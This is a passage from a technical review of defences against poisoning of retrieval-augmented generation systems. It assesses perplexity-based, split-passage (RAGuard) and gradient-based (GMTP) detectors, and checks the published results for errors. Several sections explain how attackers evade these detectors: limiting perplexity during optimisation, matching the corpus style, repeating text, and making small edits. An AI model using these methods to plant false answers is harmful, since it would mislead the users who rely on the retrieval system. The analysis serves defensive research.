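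However, PoisonedRAG gave the highest FPR for both filters in all five collections, which small numbers alone don't explain. The researchers may have used a different threshold for each attack, with a lower one for PoisonedRAG because its passages are harder to separate from clean text. That would raise the FPR in every collection. The published description neither confirms nor rules this out.

#### An accuracy column that leaves out false alarms

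The paper also reports "detection accuracy", which it defines as the share of all texts, poisoned and clean, that a detector classifies correctly. The reported numbers don't match that definition. In 32 of the 40 results for the two baselines, the accuracy is exactly 1 − FNR, the share of poisoned passages caught, and in the other eight it differs from that by at most 0.024. The column therefore leaves out false alarms.

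For PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the reported accuracy is 59.3% for the whole-text filter and 70.8% for the windowed one. On a test set with equal numbers of poisoned and clean passages, the paper's own definition would give

$$\frac{59.3+30.3}{2}=44.8\%\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{70.8+79.6}{2}=75.2\%.$$

The column thus makes the whole-text filter look better than it was and the gap between the two filters look smaller.

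#### "Consistently fail"

Across the five collections and four attacks, the windowed filter caught between 71% and 84.5% of the poisoned passages. The paper therefore overstates its results when it leaves the two baselines out of some later experiments because they "consistently fail to detect poisoned texts". The filter's false alarms are a better reason to reject it.

The effect on the answers was also large. With no defence, PoisonedRAG left the system unable to answer any of the target questions correctly on Natural Questions, MS MARCO or HotpotQA. The two perplexity filters are missing from the paper's comparison with defences that do not try to detect poison. The best of those was RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. Placing the results side by side gives these shares of target questions answered correctly under PoisonedRAG:

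| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RobustRAG | 63.2% | 57.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole-text perplexity | 65.9% | 66.8% | 51.5% |
| Windowed perplexity | 80.7% | 81.9% | 82.3% |

The windowed filter did better than RobustRAG on all three collections, despite missing more than a quarter of the poisoned passages. If the misses were independent, it would have removed all five poisoned passages for only about 18% of the target questions in Natural Questions. The system answered 80.7% of the target questions correctly, so unless the misses were concentrated on a few questions, it must often have reached the right answer with a poisoned passage still present.

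### False alarms across a whole corpus

The windowed filter's FPR of 13.6% on Natural Questions without an attack would have very different costs at the two stages where a detector can run. Suppose the rate held for the entire corpus. The filter would flag

$$0.136\times 2{,}681{,}468\approx 365{,}000$$

clean texts. An attacker who targeted 100 questions with five passages each would have added 500 poisoned ones, and at a miss rate of 29.2% the filter would catch 354 of them. About one flagged text in 1,000 would be poisoned. A person who spent one minute on each would need roughly 6,000 hours to check them all, or about three years of full-time work.

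The 13.6% FPR probably comes from retrieved passages, so the rate for the corpus could be higher or lower. The difference hardly matters, because the FPR would have to be below 0.02%, about 700 times lower, for false alarms not to outnumber the 500 poisoned texts. Even setting a threshold that strict would require tens of thousands of clean texts, since only about one in 5,400 should exceed it.

The same FPR is more tolerable when the filter runs after retrieval. A system that retrieves five clean passages would lose an average of 0.68 of them per question, and about half of all questions would lose at least one. Yet in the test without an attack, the system with the windowed filter answered all 100 target questions correctly. These were closed questions with short, definite answers, which the remaining passages could often supply. A question that depends on a single document, such as a table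 of prices or a list of part numbers, would be more vulnerable, because a windowed filter tends to remove such text.

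## Splitting a passage into two parts and comparing their scores

RAGuard splits each retrieved passage in half and compares the two halves' scores. The halves are long enough to avoid much of the noise in 10-token windows. *RAGuard* (2026) describes a different defence with the same name, which tests a passage by removing it and checking how the model's answer changes.

### How RAGuard decides

RAGuard filters passages after retrieval, and it retrieves $N=3k$ of them instead of the usual $k$, or 15 when $k=5$. PoisonedRAG passages can take all of the top five places, so deleting them from the usual five would leave the language model with no passages. Retrieving 15 should also bring in about ten clean ones. After filtering, the system gives the model the top $k$ remaining passages.

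The detector cuts each of the $N$ passages in half and computes the log-perplexity of each half, $L_1$ and $L_2$. It then needs two scores, the perplexity difference and the perplexity maximum:

$$PD=L_1-L_2,\qquad PM=\max(L_1,L_2).$$

One sentence in the RAGuard paper has the method splitting the "query", but the algorithm splits the retrieved text.

RAGuard sets its thresholds by computing the same scores for 1,000 random texts from the corpus and taking percentiles at a level of 2.5%. It treats a PM above the 97.5th percentile as suspicious. Kumar and Sahaym, who rebuilt the detector, count one two-sided test and two one-sided tests. The two-sided test is presumably the one on PD, since either half could be the garbled one. If so, RAGuard flags a PD in the lowest or highest 2.5% of the sample.

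The third test measures similarity to the question instead of perplexity, and flags passages that are unusually similar. PoisonedRAG's openings are designed to create this similarity. RAGuard removes a passage if any of the three tests flags it.

The PD test should flag 5% of random corpus texts, and each of the other two tests 2.5%. The combined FPR is therefore between 5%, if the tests overlap completely, and 10%, if they never overlap. A sample of 1,000 texts is large enough to set these thresholds, with a standard error of about half a percentage point for each 2.5% tail. About five out of six such samples will contain no poison, even if an attacker has added 500 passages to the 2.68 million in Natural Questions.

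### What the difference and the maximum detect

Take the 200-token passage again, with 180 tokens averaging 3 nats and 20 optimised tokens averaging 8. If all 20 are in the first half, the halves score

$$L_1=\frac{20\times 8+80\times 3}{100}=4.0,\qquad L_2=3.0,$$

so PD is 1.0 and PM is 4.0. The whole passage scores 3.5. Splitting has doubled the garbled share of the text being scored, from 10% to 20%, and so doubled the rise in log-perplexity.

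Whether that helps depends on how much clean passages vary. The table below uses the earlier assumption that clean tokens average 3 nats with a standard deviation of 3. In the first pair of columns, all clean passages have the same underlying level. In the second pair, the level varies with subject and style, so that whole-text scores have the standard deviation of 0.45 nats that Zhang and colleagues measured for clean web snippets. Each threshold flags 2.5% of clean passages, counting only the upper tail for PD.

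| Score | Poisoned passage | Threshold, same level | Caught | Threshold, varying levels | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 3.5 | 3.42 | 65% | 3.88 | 20% |
| PM | 4.0 | 3.67 | 86% | 4.09 | 43% |
| PD | 1.0 | 0.83 | 65% | 0.83 | 65% |

PD is no better than whole-text perplexity when every passage has the same level. It does better when levels vary between passages, because subtracting one half's score from the other's cancels whatever the two halves have in common. A rambling forum post and a polished encyclopedia entry can therefore both have a PD near zero. The calculation favors PD by assuming that a clean passage keeps the same level throughout, which isn't true of a page that moves from prose to a table of part numbers.

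PD misses a passage when both halves have equally high scores, as they can in Zhong and colleagues' fully optimised passages. If both halves average 8 nats, PD is zero but PM is 8, which is why RAGuard needs PM as well. If the attacker in the example put ten optimised tokens in each half, both halves would average 3.5 nats. PD would again be zero, and PM would be below its threshold.

PoisonedRAG always puts its optimised text at the front, which suits the split. In the iPhone SE example, 9 of the 41 words are garbled, all in the first half. If each word is one token, and garbled and clean words again score 8 and 3 nats, the first half averages about 5.25 nats and the second 3. The first half's perplexity is then more than nine times the second's, while the whole passage's perplexity is only about three times that of the clean prose.

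Dilution is a problem again in long passages. With the same 20 tokens at the start of a 1,000-token passage, the halves score 3.2 and 3.0, so PD is only 0.2. Fluent poison raises neither score, whatever its length.

Short passages are also a problem because their halves contain fewer tokens, which makes the scores noisier. Kumar and Sahaym report a median of 36 words for PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions and 81 for clean ones. If the thresholds were set on clean 81-word passages, again treating words as tokens, a 36-word passage with the same token statistics would exceed one of the PD thresholds about 19% of the time, compared with 5% for the longer passages. Some of RAGuard's detections could therefore occur because the poisoned passages are short, and short clean passages would trigger more false alarms.

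### The published results

The researchers, who presented RAGuard at the 2025 IEEE Big Data conference, tested it in the same way as the whole-text and windowed filters, on five collections and four attacks. On Natural Questions, RAGuard's results were:

| Attack | Missed | FPR | Target questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 4.3% | 100% |
| Planted instructions | 7.9% | 5.7% | 98.2% |
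| Passages retrieved when a question contains a trigger | 8.4% | 5.4% | 97.8% |
| Jamming | 0.2% | 9.8% | 100% |
| PoisonedRAG | 3.8% | 2.8% | 99.9% |

Against PoisonedRAG in the other four collections, RAGuard missed between 3.2% and 7.7% of the poisoned passages, with an FPR between 1.9% and 9.9%. The windowed filter did far worse on Natural Questions, with a miss rate of 29.2% and an FPR of 20.4%. The paper's stated default similarity measure is the dot product, but the PoisonedRAG row matches its results for cosine similarity. With the dot product, RAGuard's miss rate on Natural Questions is 4.6% and its FPR is 3.7%.

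Both the wider retrieval and the filter contribute to the high share of correct answers. Answer accuracy rose steadily with $N$ before levelling off, while the miss rate hardly changed. If the baselines filtered only the usual five passages, they had fewer clean passages left to answer from, which would give RAGuard an advantage in answer accuracy unrelated to perplexity.

Accuracy began to fall when the attacker added more than seven poisoned passages per question, although the miss rate stayed about the same. Most questions had no more than five relevant clean texts in the corpus, so retrieving more passages couldn't supply more good evidence. The researchers argue that adding so many poisoned passages is impractical, because they cost money to write and an operator would probably notice them. But a large public corpus may not have an operator watching that closely.

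They also tried two other scoring models. Against PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, RAGuard missed 3.8% with GPT-2, 4.9% with Bloomz-560M and 6.6% with a model they call Facebook-1.3B. They infer that models with more parameters do better, and they name GPT-2 as an example of a larger model. GPT-2 comes in four sizes, from 124 million parameters to 1.5 billion. Whichever they used, the results don't consistently improve with size, because the 1.3-billion model did worse than the 560-million one. If they used the smallest GPT-2, the miss rate rose with size, which contradicts their conclusion.

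The comparison may be weak evidence about the models. Facebook-1.3B had a higher miss rate than GPT-2 in all 12 combinations of attack and collection, but it also had a lower FPR in all 12. For planted instructions on Natural Questions, it missed 10.5% of the poisoned passages with an FPR of 3.8%, while GPT-2 missed 7.9% with an FPR of 5.7%. A threshold that flagged more passages might have lowered Facebook-1.3B's miss rate to GPT-2's. One row also looks like a copying error, since 11 of the 12 figures for jamming on MS MARCO match those for jamming on Natural Questions.

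### Removing the tests one at a time

The researchers then ran versions of RAGuard with some of its tests missing. In one version they left the passage whole and used its overall perplexity together with the similarity test. Each cell gives the share of PoisonedRAG passages missed, followed by the FPR:

| Tests used | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.8% / 2.8% | 7.6% / 3.9% | 5.9% / 9.9% |
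| PD and PM | 10.7% / 4.3% | 35.0% / 2.5% | 29.5% / 4.6% |
| Similarity | 30.5% / 4.7% | 79.8% / 13.5% | 50.2% / 11.7% |
| PD and similarity | 7.3% / 40.0% | 5.9% / 46.0% | 6.8% / 43.1% |
| PM and similarity | 5.5% / 14.3% | 8.0% / 17.4% | 7.5% / 16.3% |
| Whole-text perplexity and similarity | 19.0% / 13.3% | 42.4% / 13.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |

Without the split, the share of poisoned passages caught falls from 96.2% to 81.0% on Natural Questions, from 92.4% to 57.6% on MS MARCO and from 94.1% to 73.6% on HotpotQA. Removing the split also replaces two perplexity tests with one and changes the false positive rate, so the drop can't be attributed to splitting alone.

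The last two rows give a cleaner comparison. Both combine the similarity test with one perplexity score. One row uses the higher of the two halves' scores, and the other uses the score of the whole passage. Their FPRs differ by at most four percentage points in every collection. Scoring the halves reduces the miss rate from 19.0% to 5.5% on Natural Questions, from 42.4% to 8.0% on MS MARCO and from 26.4% to 7.5% on HotpotQA. This is the best published evidence that splitting helps, and it is consistent with passages that open with garbled text and continue in clean prose.

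The second row gives the results for the two perplexity tests, PD and PM, used alone. They missed 35.0% of the poisoned passages on MS MARCO and 29.5% on HotpotQA, compared with 28.5% and 27.4% for the windowed filter. But the windowed filter flagged nearly 20% of the clean passages in each collection, while PD and PM together flagged less than 5%. On Natural Questions, PD and PM missed fewer poisoned passages and flagged fewer clean ones than the windowed filter.

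### Results that contradict each other

A passage fails RAGuard if any test flags it, so adding a test can never reduce the number of flagged passages. The full method should therefore have at least as high an FPR as any version that uses only some of its tests. But on Natural Questions, the full method has an FPR of 2.8%, while the version with only PD and similarity has an FPR of 40.0%. Excluding the version that doesn't split the passage, the full method has the lower FPR in 10 of the 12 comparisons across the three collections.

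The detection rates for poisoned passages have the same problem. On MS MARCO, PD and PM together catch 65.0% and similarity catches 20.2%. Even if there were no overlap between the passages they catch, the combined tests could catch at most 85.2%, but the paper reports 92.4% for the full method.

The smaller versions' results are also inconsistent with each other. On Natural Questions, PD and PM flag 4.3% of clean passages and similarity flags 4.7%, so PD with similarity can flag at most 9.0%, but the reported figure is more than four times that.

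Requiring a passage to fail all three tests wouldn't resolve this. The full method would then flag fewer clean passages, but it would also catch fewer poisoned ones, and in most of the comparisons it catches more. The researchers may have chosen new thresholds for each version, or measured the versions on different passages. If they changed the thresholds, the comparison of PM with whole-text perplexity is still useful, because the FPRs are close regardless of how the thresholds were set. If they used different passages, the comparison is much weaker.

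#### A similarity threshold that would flag everything

The similarity test can't work as described. If its threshold is the 97.5th percentile of similarity between the question and 1,000 random corpus texts, all the passages RAGuard examines should be above it, whether clean or poisoned, because they are the 15 most similar texts in the whole corpus. In Natural Questions, about 67,000 of the 2.68 million texts are above the true 97.5th percentile for any question. There is a 99.4% chance that none of the 1,000 random texts is as similar to the question as the fifteenth-ranked passage.

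The FPR of the similarity test should therefore be close to 100%, and an operator who followed the paper's description exactly would delete everything the retriever returned. But the paper reports an FPR of 4.7% on Natural Questions and 13.5% on MS MARCO, so the researchers probably used a different reference set, such as clean passages retrieved for other questions. Kumar and Sahaym set all their thresholds that way, which avoids the problem.

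PD and PM don't have this flaw because they don't use the question. But retrieved passages may still differ from random ones in length and style, so clean passages retrieved for other questions would be a better reference set for PD and PM too.

### The accuracy bound

The RAGuard paper includes a theorem that is supposed to guarantee a minimum share of correct answers. Let $\rho$ be the largest share of the corpus that can be poisoned, and $\beta$ the probability that a poisoned passage gets through all three tests. The proof assumes that the model answers correctly whenever fewer than half of its $k$ passages are poisoned. Writing $x=\rho\beta$, the theorem states

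$$\text{share correct}\;\geq\;1-e^{-ck},\qquad c=\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x\right)^2x.$$

The proof requires $x$ to be below one half. In that range, $c$ is greatest at $x=1/6$, where it equals $1/162$. With $k=5$, the guarantee is therefore at most $1-e^{-5/162}$, or about 3%, for any filter. Reaching 90% would take at least 373 passages per question. The guarantee also gets worse as the filter improves. It approaches zero as $\beta$ does, and a perfect filter has a guarantee of 0%.

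An algebra slip causes most of this. The proof uses a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a random count is likely to exceed its average. For an average of $\mu=kx$ and a relative excess of $\delta=(\tfrac12-x)/x$, the exponent in the bound is

$$\frac{\delta^2\mu}{3}=\frac{k\left(\tfrac12-x\right)^2}{3x}.$$

The proof multiplies by $x$ where it should divide. Correcting that isn't enough, because this form of the bound holds only when $\delta \le 1$, which requires $x$ to be at least one quarter. For $k=5$, the bound isn't needed, because the proof treats the five passages as independent and the binomial distribution gives the exact chance that three or more are poisoned. At $x=1/6$ that chance is about 3.5%, which would give a guarantee of 96.5%, compared with the theorem's 3%.

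The repaired bound would still depend on the proof's bad assumption that the poisoned share is no higher among the retrieved passages than in the corpus, as if retrieval were random. With 500 poisoned passages among 2.68 million, there would then be at most 0.003 poisoned passages in the top 15 on average. But the attacker builds passages to rank highly, and in Zou and colleagues' experiment nearly all five reached the top.

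If each of the five poisoned passages for a question independently has a 3.8% chance of getting past RAGuard, three or more will get past it for about one question in 2,000. The true rate is probably higher, because the five passages make the same false claim in similar words and so will tend to pass or fail together.

### Rewritten passages

The researchers also report two adaptive attacks that they call strong. In the first, GPT-4 supposedly paraphrases the poisoned passages. But the prompt they print contains only a question, the attacker's answer, and a request for texts that would lead other models to that answer. It includes no passage to paraphrase and no mention of detection. In the second, people rewrite the poisoned passages by hand to resemble clean ones.

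RAGuard missed between 4.3% and 7.7% of the GPT-4 passages, depending on the collection, and between 0.8% and 2.3% of those rewritten by hand. In all five collections, the hand-rewritten passages were easier to catch than the original PoisonedRAG ones, so they are a poor test of how well the detector resists attack.

The attacker did not use RAGuard's scores in either test. The attacker could have run GPT-2, computed PD and PM for each draft, and kept the drafts that scored like ordinary text. The results therefore show how RAGuard handles different writing, but they don't show how it handles an adaptive attack in the usual sense.

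The GPT-4 result is also hard to explain. Text written entirely by GPT-4 has no optimised opening, so PD and PM have no garbled half to detect. On MS MARCO, the similarity test alone caught only 20.2% of the PoisonedRAG passages, but the full method caught 93.3% of the GPT-4 ones. Unless the GPT-4 passages were much more similar to the questions than the PoisonedRAG ones, the perplexity tests must have caught most of them. Other tests of perplexity on fluent poison give no reason to expect that.

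### An independent version

Kumar and Sahaym found no official code for RAGuard, so they wrote their own version and tested it on the passages that Zou and colleagues released for Natural Questions. They used GPT-2 for the scores and filtered ten passages per question. They tested each passage twice, once as PoisonedRAG inserts it, with the question at the front, and once with the question deleted:

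| Passages | Missed | FPR | AUC | Missed when the FPR is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the question | 19.1% | 6.5% | 0.953 | 21.6% |
| Without the question | 76.3% | 6.1% | 0.758 | 79.6% |

Even with the question in place, the miss rate is five times the 3.8% in the RAGuard paper. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Kumar and Sahaym used 40 questions, a smaller corpus and a different retriever, and set the thresholds on at most 200 clean passages. Their poisoned passages also came from the version of PoisonedRAG that has no access to the retriever, so none had an optimised opening.

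The second row suggests that most of the detections came from the similarity test. Deleting the question from a passage lowers the passage's similarity to it, and the share caught fell from 80.9% to 23.7%. That 23.7% is the share caught by all three tests together, so PD and PM cannot have caught more. Ranking the same question-less passages only by how short they are gave an AUC of 0.864, higher than RAGuard's 0.758, but caught none of them at an FPR of 5%.

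Another table in the same preprint gives RAGuard a miss rate of 16.2% on passages also labeled as lacking the question. That label is probably wrong, because the retriever returned 99% of the passages in that table, the same rate as for passages with the question. The rate for passages without the question was 93%.

Kumar and Sahaym also tested RAGuard on poisoned passages they generated from PoisonedRAG's template for three specialist collections. It missed none of the medical passages, 7.8% of the legal ones and 14.6% of the financial ones, with a false positive rate between 10% and 12%. These passages were easier to detect than text from GPT-4. A plain threshold on GPT-2 perplexity, which missed every poisoned passage released for Natural Questions, caught 94% of the medical ones with no false positives.

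Splitting a passage into two parts limits dilution but does not prevent it. Padding the medical passages to the length of clean ones sharply raised the miss rate when the filler was real medical prose. RAGuard missed 51.9% of those passages, but none of the ones padded with the same words shuffled or with invented words. The original passages had a median of 42 words, so the padded ones were mostly filler, and some of it must have been in both halves. Real prose diluted the suspicious text, while the nonsense filler was itself improbable. On the legal passages, padding with real prose raised the miss rate from 7.8% to 27.9%.

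Comparing the halves should be most useful for passages with an optimised opening followed by clean prose, but these tests included no such passages. The only evidence that splitting helps with them comes from the RAGuard paper, whose tables contradict each other. A new test would need passages from the version of PoisonedRAG that optimises its openings, the same thresholds throughout, and separate counts of the passages flagged by PD, PM and similarity.

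## Poisoned text written with the filter in mind

Nobody in the RAGuard tests adjusted the poisoned passages to evade the filter's scoring. An attacker can do this by limiting perplexity while optimising the text, imitating documents already in the corpus, repeating text, or keeping the edits small.

The tests below all gave each document a single score, so their results are about whole-text perplexity. The conclusions about windowed and two-part filters are inferences from those results, using the same illustrative figures as before: ordinary tokens average 3 nats with a standard deviation of 3, and optimised tokens average 8.

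### A perplexity limit during optimisation

An attacker who swaps tokens to raise a target score can reject any swap that pushes the passage's perplexity too high. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Joint-GCG* with an attack that puts 32 optimised tokens in front of a PoisonedRAG passage. The tokens make the passage more likely to be retrieved and the model more likely to give the false answer. In a published example, they are unrelated words and fragments, including "servlet", "breathtaking" and "Darth". Without a perplexity limit, the passages had noticeably higher perplexity than ordinary MS MARCO text.

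The researchers then limited the passages' perplexity to the collection's normal range. They planted one passage for each of 100 MS MARCO questions, with Contriever as the retriever and Qwen2-7B writing the answers. The system gave the attacker's answer to 49% of the questions with unoptimised passages, and to 73.3% after 32 optimisation steps under the limit. (The 49% comes from the paper's tables; its text gives 54%.) Without the limit, the rate was 96.3% after 64 steps.

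The limit therefore weakened the attack by at most 23 percentage points, if extra steps don't make the attack worse. Some of that gap probably comes from running half as many steps. The paper concludes that simple perplexity filtering is inadequate against this attack, but it doesn't state the limit or report how many of the limited passages a filter would flag. If the limit was near the highest clean score, a filter set to flag 1% of clean text could still catch many of those passages.

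The attack in *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) starts from an ordinary passage on the right subject, alters some words to improve retrieval, and adds a sentence containing the false answer. It keeps the passage's GPT-2 perplexity below 50. Clean Natural Questions passages had a mean perplexity of 28.4, and 95% of them scored below 48.6, so a filter with a threshold of 50 would flag just under 5% of clean text.

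The finished passages had a mean perplexity of 32.4, and a separate check with the same threshold flagged 8.7% of them. Passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method had a mean perplexity of 847, and the check flagged 94.2% of them. The paper's text attributes the 94.2% to Joint-GCG, but its table of detection rates doesn't include that attack.

The check flagged some passages even though the attack rejects any with perplexity above 50. Qian suggests that the attacker's program and the defender's may have cut or cleaned the text differently. The check may instead have used a different scoring model. In a sample of 500 poisoned documents, 91.3% also passed a threshold set for Llama-2-7B. The other 8.7% failed, exactly the rate for the separate check. The paper doesn't connect the two figures. If they measure the same thing, a defender who kept the scoring model secret would have caught fewer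 than one in ten of these passages.

Qian also ran the attack with a stricter and a looser limit. The last column below estimates how many clean passages a filter would flag at each limit, assuming that clean scores follow a normal distribution:

| Perplexity limit | Mean perplexity, poisoned | Passage in top ten | Attacker's answer given | Clean passages above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 53.7 | 87.9% | 59.1% | under 1% |
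| 50 | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% | just under 5% |
| 30 | 24.7 | 76.3% | 49.2% | about 45% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 30 would cut the attacker's success rate by about 10 points, but it would also discard nearly half the clean passages. The attacker could make up the loss by planting more passages. At the limit of 50, planting three per question instead of one raised the success rate from 57.5% to 69.2%.

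The table has no row for an attack without a limit. In the same test, Qian's re-implementation of Joint-GCG, which had no limit, produced the attacker's answer for 62.8% of questions, with a mean perplexity of 156.3. That success rate is about five percentage points higher than the limited attack's, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

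### What windowed and two-part filters would see

An 82-token passage similar to those in the Joint-GCG test, with 32 optimised tokens followed by 50 ordinary ones, would have a perplexity of about 141, not far from the mean that Qian measured. To lower the perplexity to 50, the attacker would have to reduce the average of the optimised tokens from 8 nats to about 5.3.

The passage would then satisfy a whole-text limit of 50, but its first half would still be much less predictable than its second, averaging 4.8 nats compared with 3.0. Suppose each filter flags 2.5% of clean passages, and clean passages vary as much as the web snippets in Zhang and colleagues' test. A filter with adjacent 10-token windows would catch roughly two thirds of poisoned passages like this one, and a filter that tests the difference between halves would catch just under 80%. These rough estimates suggest that keeping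 the whole passage under a limit only partly protects it from filters that score its parts.

Qian's passages would probably be harder to catch this way. A 120-token passage with a perplexity of 32.4 can contain about 11 optimised tokens at 8 nats each. If those tokens are scattered, each 10-token window contains about one of them and averages 3.5 nats, well within the clean range, and the two halves of the passage score about the same. A windowed filter is more likely to catch the passage if the optimised tokens are close together.

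The paper reports that a detector labelled RAGuard caught 34.2% of the passages. A note describes it as a simplified version trained on Zhong and colleagues' passages, whereas the two-part filter sets its thresholds on ordinary corpus text, so the result is not evidence about the two-part filter. The table also gives no false positive rates.

An attacker who knew about either filter could apply the limit to every window or to each half. Neither paper measured how much that would reduce the attack's success rate.

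### Matching the style of the corpus

A planted sentence raises perplexity very little if it continues an existing passage in the same style and vocabulary. Qian's attack asks a language model for such a sentence. The paper reports results with parts of the attack removed:

| Version | Mean perplexity | Passage in top ten | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passage with the added sentence | 26.1 | 38.2% | 14.7% |
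| Passage altered for retrieval, no false claim | 30.8 | 84.6% | 21.3% |
| Both | 32.4 | 84.6% | 57.5% |

The passages in the first row contain the false claim, yet their mean perplexity is below the clean mean of 28.4. Most of the difference between the first and last rows comes from the words altered for retrieval. A whole-text filter would therefore have almost nothing to detect in the first-row passages. Neither of the other filters would do much better, because the added sentence has no run of improbable tokens and resembles the text before it, so the two halves should score about the same.

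Style matching alone was a weak attack here because the added sentence often pushed the passage out of the top ten. But an attacker can get fluent text retrieved in other ways. PoisonedRAG, for example, puts the question in front of the text.

The retrieval rate in the last two rows is suspiciously unchanged. Adding a sentence to the altered passage left it at 84.6%, even though adding one to an unaltered passage badly hurt that passage's rank. Qian explains that both rows use the same altered passage, but also notes that a passage's rank depends on its entire text, including the new sentence. If the rate was measured before the sentence was added, the finished passages may be retrieved less often.

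Qian's re-implemented PoisonedRAG passages had a mean perplexity of 412.6, and the threshold of 50 caught 78.6% of them. The filter appears to do much better here than in Zou and colleagues' own results. However, the high mean suggests that Qian's version contained a lot of optimised text, so the 78.6% probably doesn't apply to the fully fluent version of the attack.

### Repeating the text

A language model is very good at predicting text it has just seen. If a document contains the same passage twice, the model gives nearly every token in the second copy a high probability, which lowers the document's perplexity. Rows of exclamation marks had low perplexity in Alon and Kamfonas's test for the same reason.

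In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, repeating the malicious text once reduced the mean GPT-2 perplexity of the 100 malicious FiQA documents from 154.1 to 14.4, well below the clean mean of 46.6. Further copies reduced it more.

Those figures are close to what the formula predicts. If the first copy has perplexity $P$ and the model predicts every later copy perfectly, a document with $m$ copies has perplexity

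$$\exp\left(\frac{\log P}{m}\right)=P^{1/m}.$$

For $P=154.1$ and $m=2$ this gives 12.4. The measured value of 14.4 implies that tokens in the second copy cost only about 0.3 nats each, compared with 5.0 in the first. (This treats the mean perplexity as if it belonged to a single typical document.)

Repetition should do nothing against a windowed filter, although the paper cites it in calling perplexity filtering fundamentally flawed. A token's score depends only on the text before it, so adding a second copy after the first leaves every score in the first copy unchanged, and the highest window score can't fall. If the filter scores each window without the earlier text, the second copy scores as high as the first.

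The result for a two-part filter depends on how it scores the second half. If the scoring model has the first half in context, the halves average about 5.0 and 0.3 nats. The difference of 4.7 is several times larger than any threshold ordinary passages would require, so repetition would make the document much easier to catch. If the filter scores the halves separately, both average about 5.0 nats, so the difference is zero and the maximum is the same as for one copy alone.

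Removing repeated passages before scoring could also protect a whole-text filter. Chunking might happen to have the same effect, since a system that puts each copy in its own chunk would score each copy separately.

Repetition may also make the attack less effective. A second copy changes the document's embedding, which could change its rank. The paper says that repetition preserves the attack's effectiveness, but it reports only perplexities for repeated documents, not retrieval rates.

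### Small edits to ordinary documents

An attacker who alters an existing document can rely on the original text to keep the average perplexity down. *Someone Hid It* adds ten optimised tokens to each document and doesn't limit their perplexity, yet the altered documents stayed within the original corpus's perplexity range. Ten tokens at 8 nats each would raise the perplexity of a 200-token document by about 27%, and that of a 1,000-token document by about 5%. Perplexity varies far more than that between clean documents.

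This attack aims to hide documents from a retriever, not to plant false answers. The attacker knows neither the question nor the retriever, but the edits still reduced retrieval of relevant documents. Averaged over four collections, a retriever based on Qwen1.5-7B returned 44.2% of the relevant documents in its top 50 results before the edits and 37.5% after. That was the largest drop among seven retrievers, while Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B showed almost no change.

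Promoting a document was much harder. Reversing the method to push one randomly chosen economics document up the rankings raised its rate of appearing in the top 50 only from 0.23% to 0.60%. These results are therefore poor evidence that a small edit can plant an answer without raising perplexity beyond the normal range.

Ten tokens can be enough to get a document retrieved when the attacker knows the question. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a ten-token prefix got malicious documents into the top five for an average of 94% of queries across 11 collections. But the rest of each document was a planted instruction, so no ordinary text diluted the prefix, and the FiQA documents had high perplexity before repetition.

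Windowed scoring suits edits like these, which match the earlier example of a 10-token garbled string in a 200-token passage. If the clean text has few improbable stretches of its own, overlapping windows would catch the string wherever it started, and adjacent windows would catch it in most alignments.

A two-part filter would do worse, because ten such tokens at the end of a 200-token document raise the second half's average by only about 0.5 nats, below the 0.83 threshold for the difference between halves.

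### How much a perplexity limit costs the attacker

In the 2023 jailbreak tests, putting more weight on low perplexity soon made the optimised strings less effective than adding no string at all. The later results suggest a much smaller loss of effectiveness, and several differences between the tests help explain this.

Unlike a jailbreak string, a poisoned passage usually doesn't have to overcome a model's training to refuse, so it can succeed without optimisation. Wang and colleagues' unoptimised passages worked for 49% of questions with one passage per question, and Zou and colleagues' fluent passages worked for 97% with five. A perplexity limit can only remove the extra success that optimisation adds to those rates, and an attacker who can plant several passages may have little need for optimisation.

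The 2023 search penalized perplexity however low it already was, so it lost effectiveness to gain fluency that the filter didn't require. Qian's attack has no penalty below 50, so the search can use any unlikely word that keeps perplexity within the limit. With the limit at 80, mean perplexity was 53.7, which shows that the search uses the extra room.

The computing time is also modest. Qian reports 15 minutes per passage, compared with 8 for Zhong and colleagues' method and 35 for Joint-GCG. Other defences hindered this attack more than the perplexity limit did. When the system combined keyword and embedding search and re-ranked the results with a second model, the attack's success rate fell from 57.5% to 41.5%. When the attacker optimised against those defences as well, the success rate recovered only to 44.1%, each passage took 51 minutes, and the mean perplexity rose to 35.7.

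The evidence still lacks a direct comparison of attacks with and without fluency constraints. Qian describes adding these constraints to attacks such as Joint-GCG as unexplored, although Wang and colleagues had already tried it. Their test ran the constrained and unconstrained versions for different numbers of steps, so it doesn't isolate how much the constraint weakens the attack. Qian's comparison also omits several recent attacks because of problems with code availability, including MIRAGE (2025), which Qian classes as fluent and which needs no access to the retriever's internals.

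The older and newer results also concern different filters. In 2023, the windowed filter stopped most of the attacks that could pass the whole-text filter. The later attacks had to meet only a whole-text limit, and they show that this is easy, as the 2023 tests had partly shown already. A limit on every window would probably be harder to meet for passages that depend on optimised tokens, but almost no harder for passages written entirely by a language model.

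## Other signals used alongside or instead of perplexity

An attacker who keeps a passage's perplexity in the normal range still has to get it retrieved and make the language model repeat the passage's claim. Both steps can leave traces that perplexity doesn't measure, and several detectors use these traces.

### Checking only the tokens that drive retrieval

GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) still looks for improbable tokens, but only among those with the most influence on retrieval. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, apply it to the passages a retriever returns. For each token $t$ in passage $T$, it computes

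$$g_t=\lVert\nabla_{e_t}S(Q,T)\rVert_2,$$

where $e_t$ is the retriever's input vector for the token and $S(Q,T)$ is the passage's similarity to the question. A large $g_t$ means that a small change to the token would change the similarity a lot. HotFlip uses gradients of the same kind to choose its swaps, so the tokens it has optimised tend to have high values.

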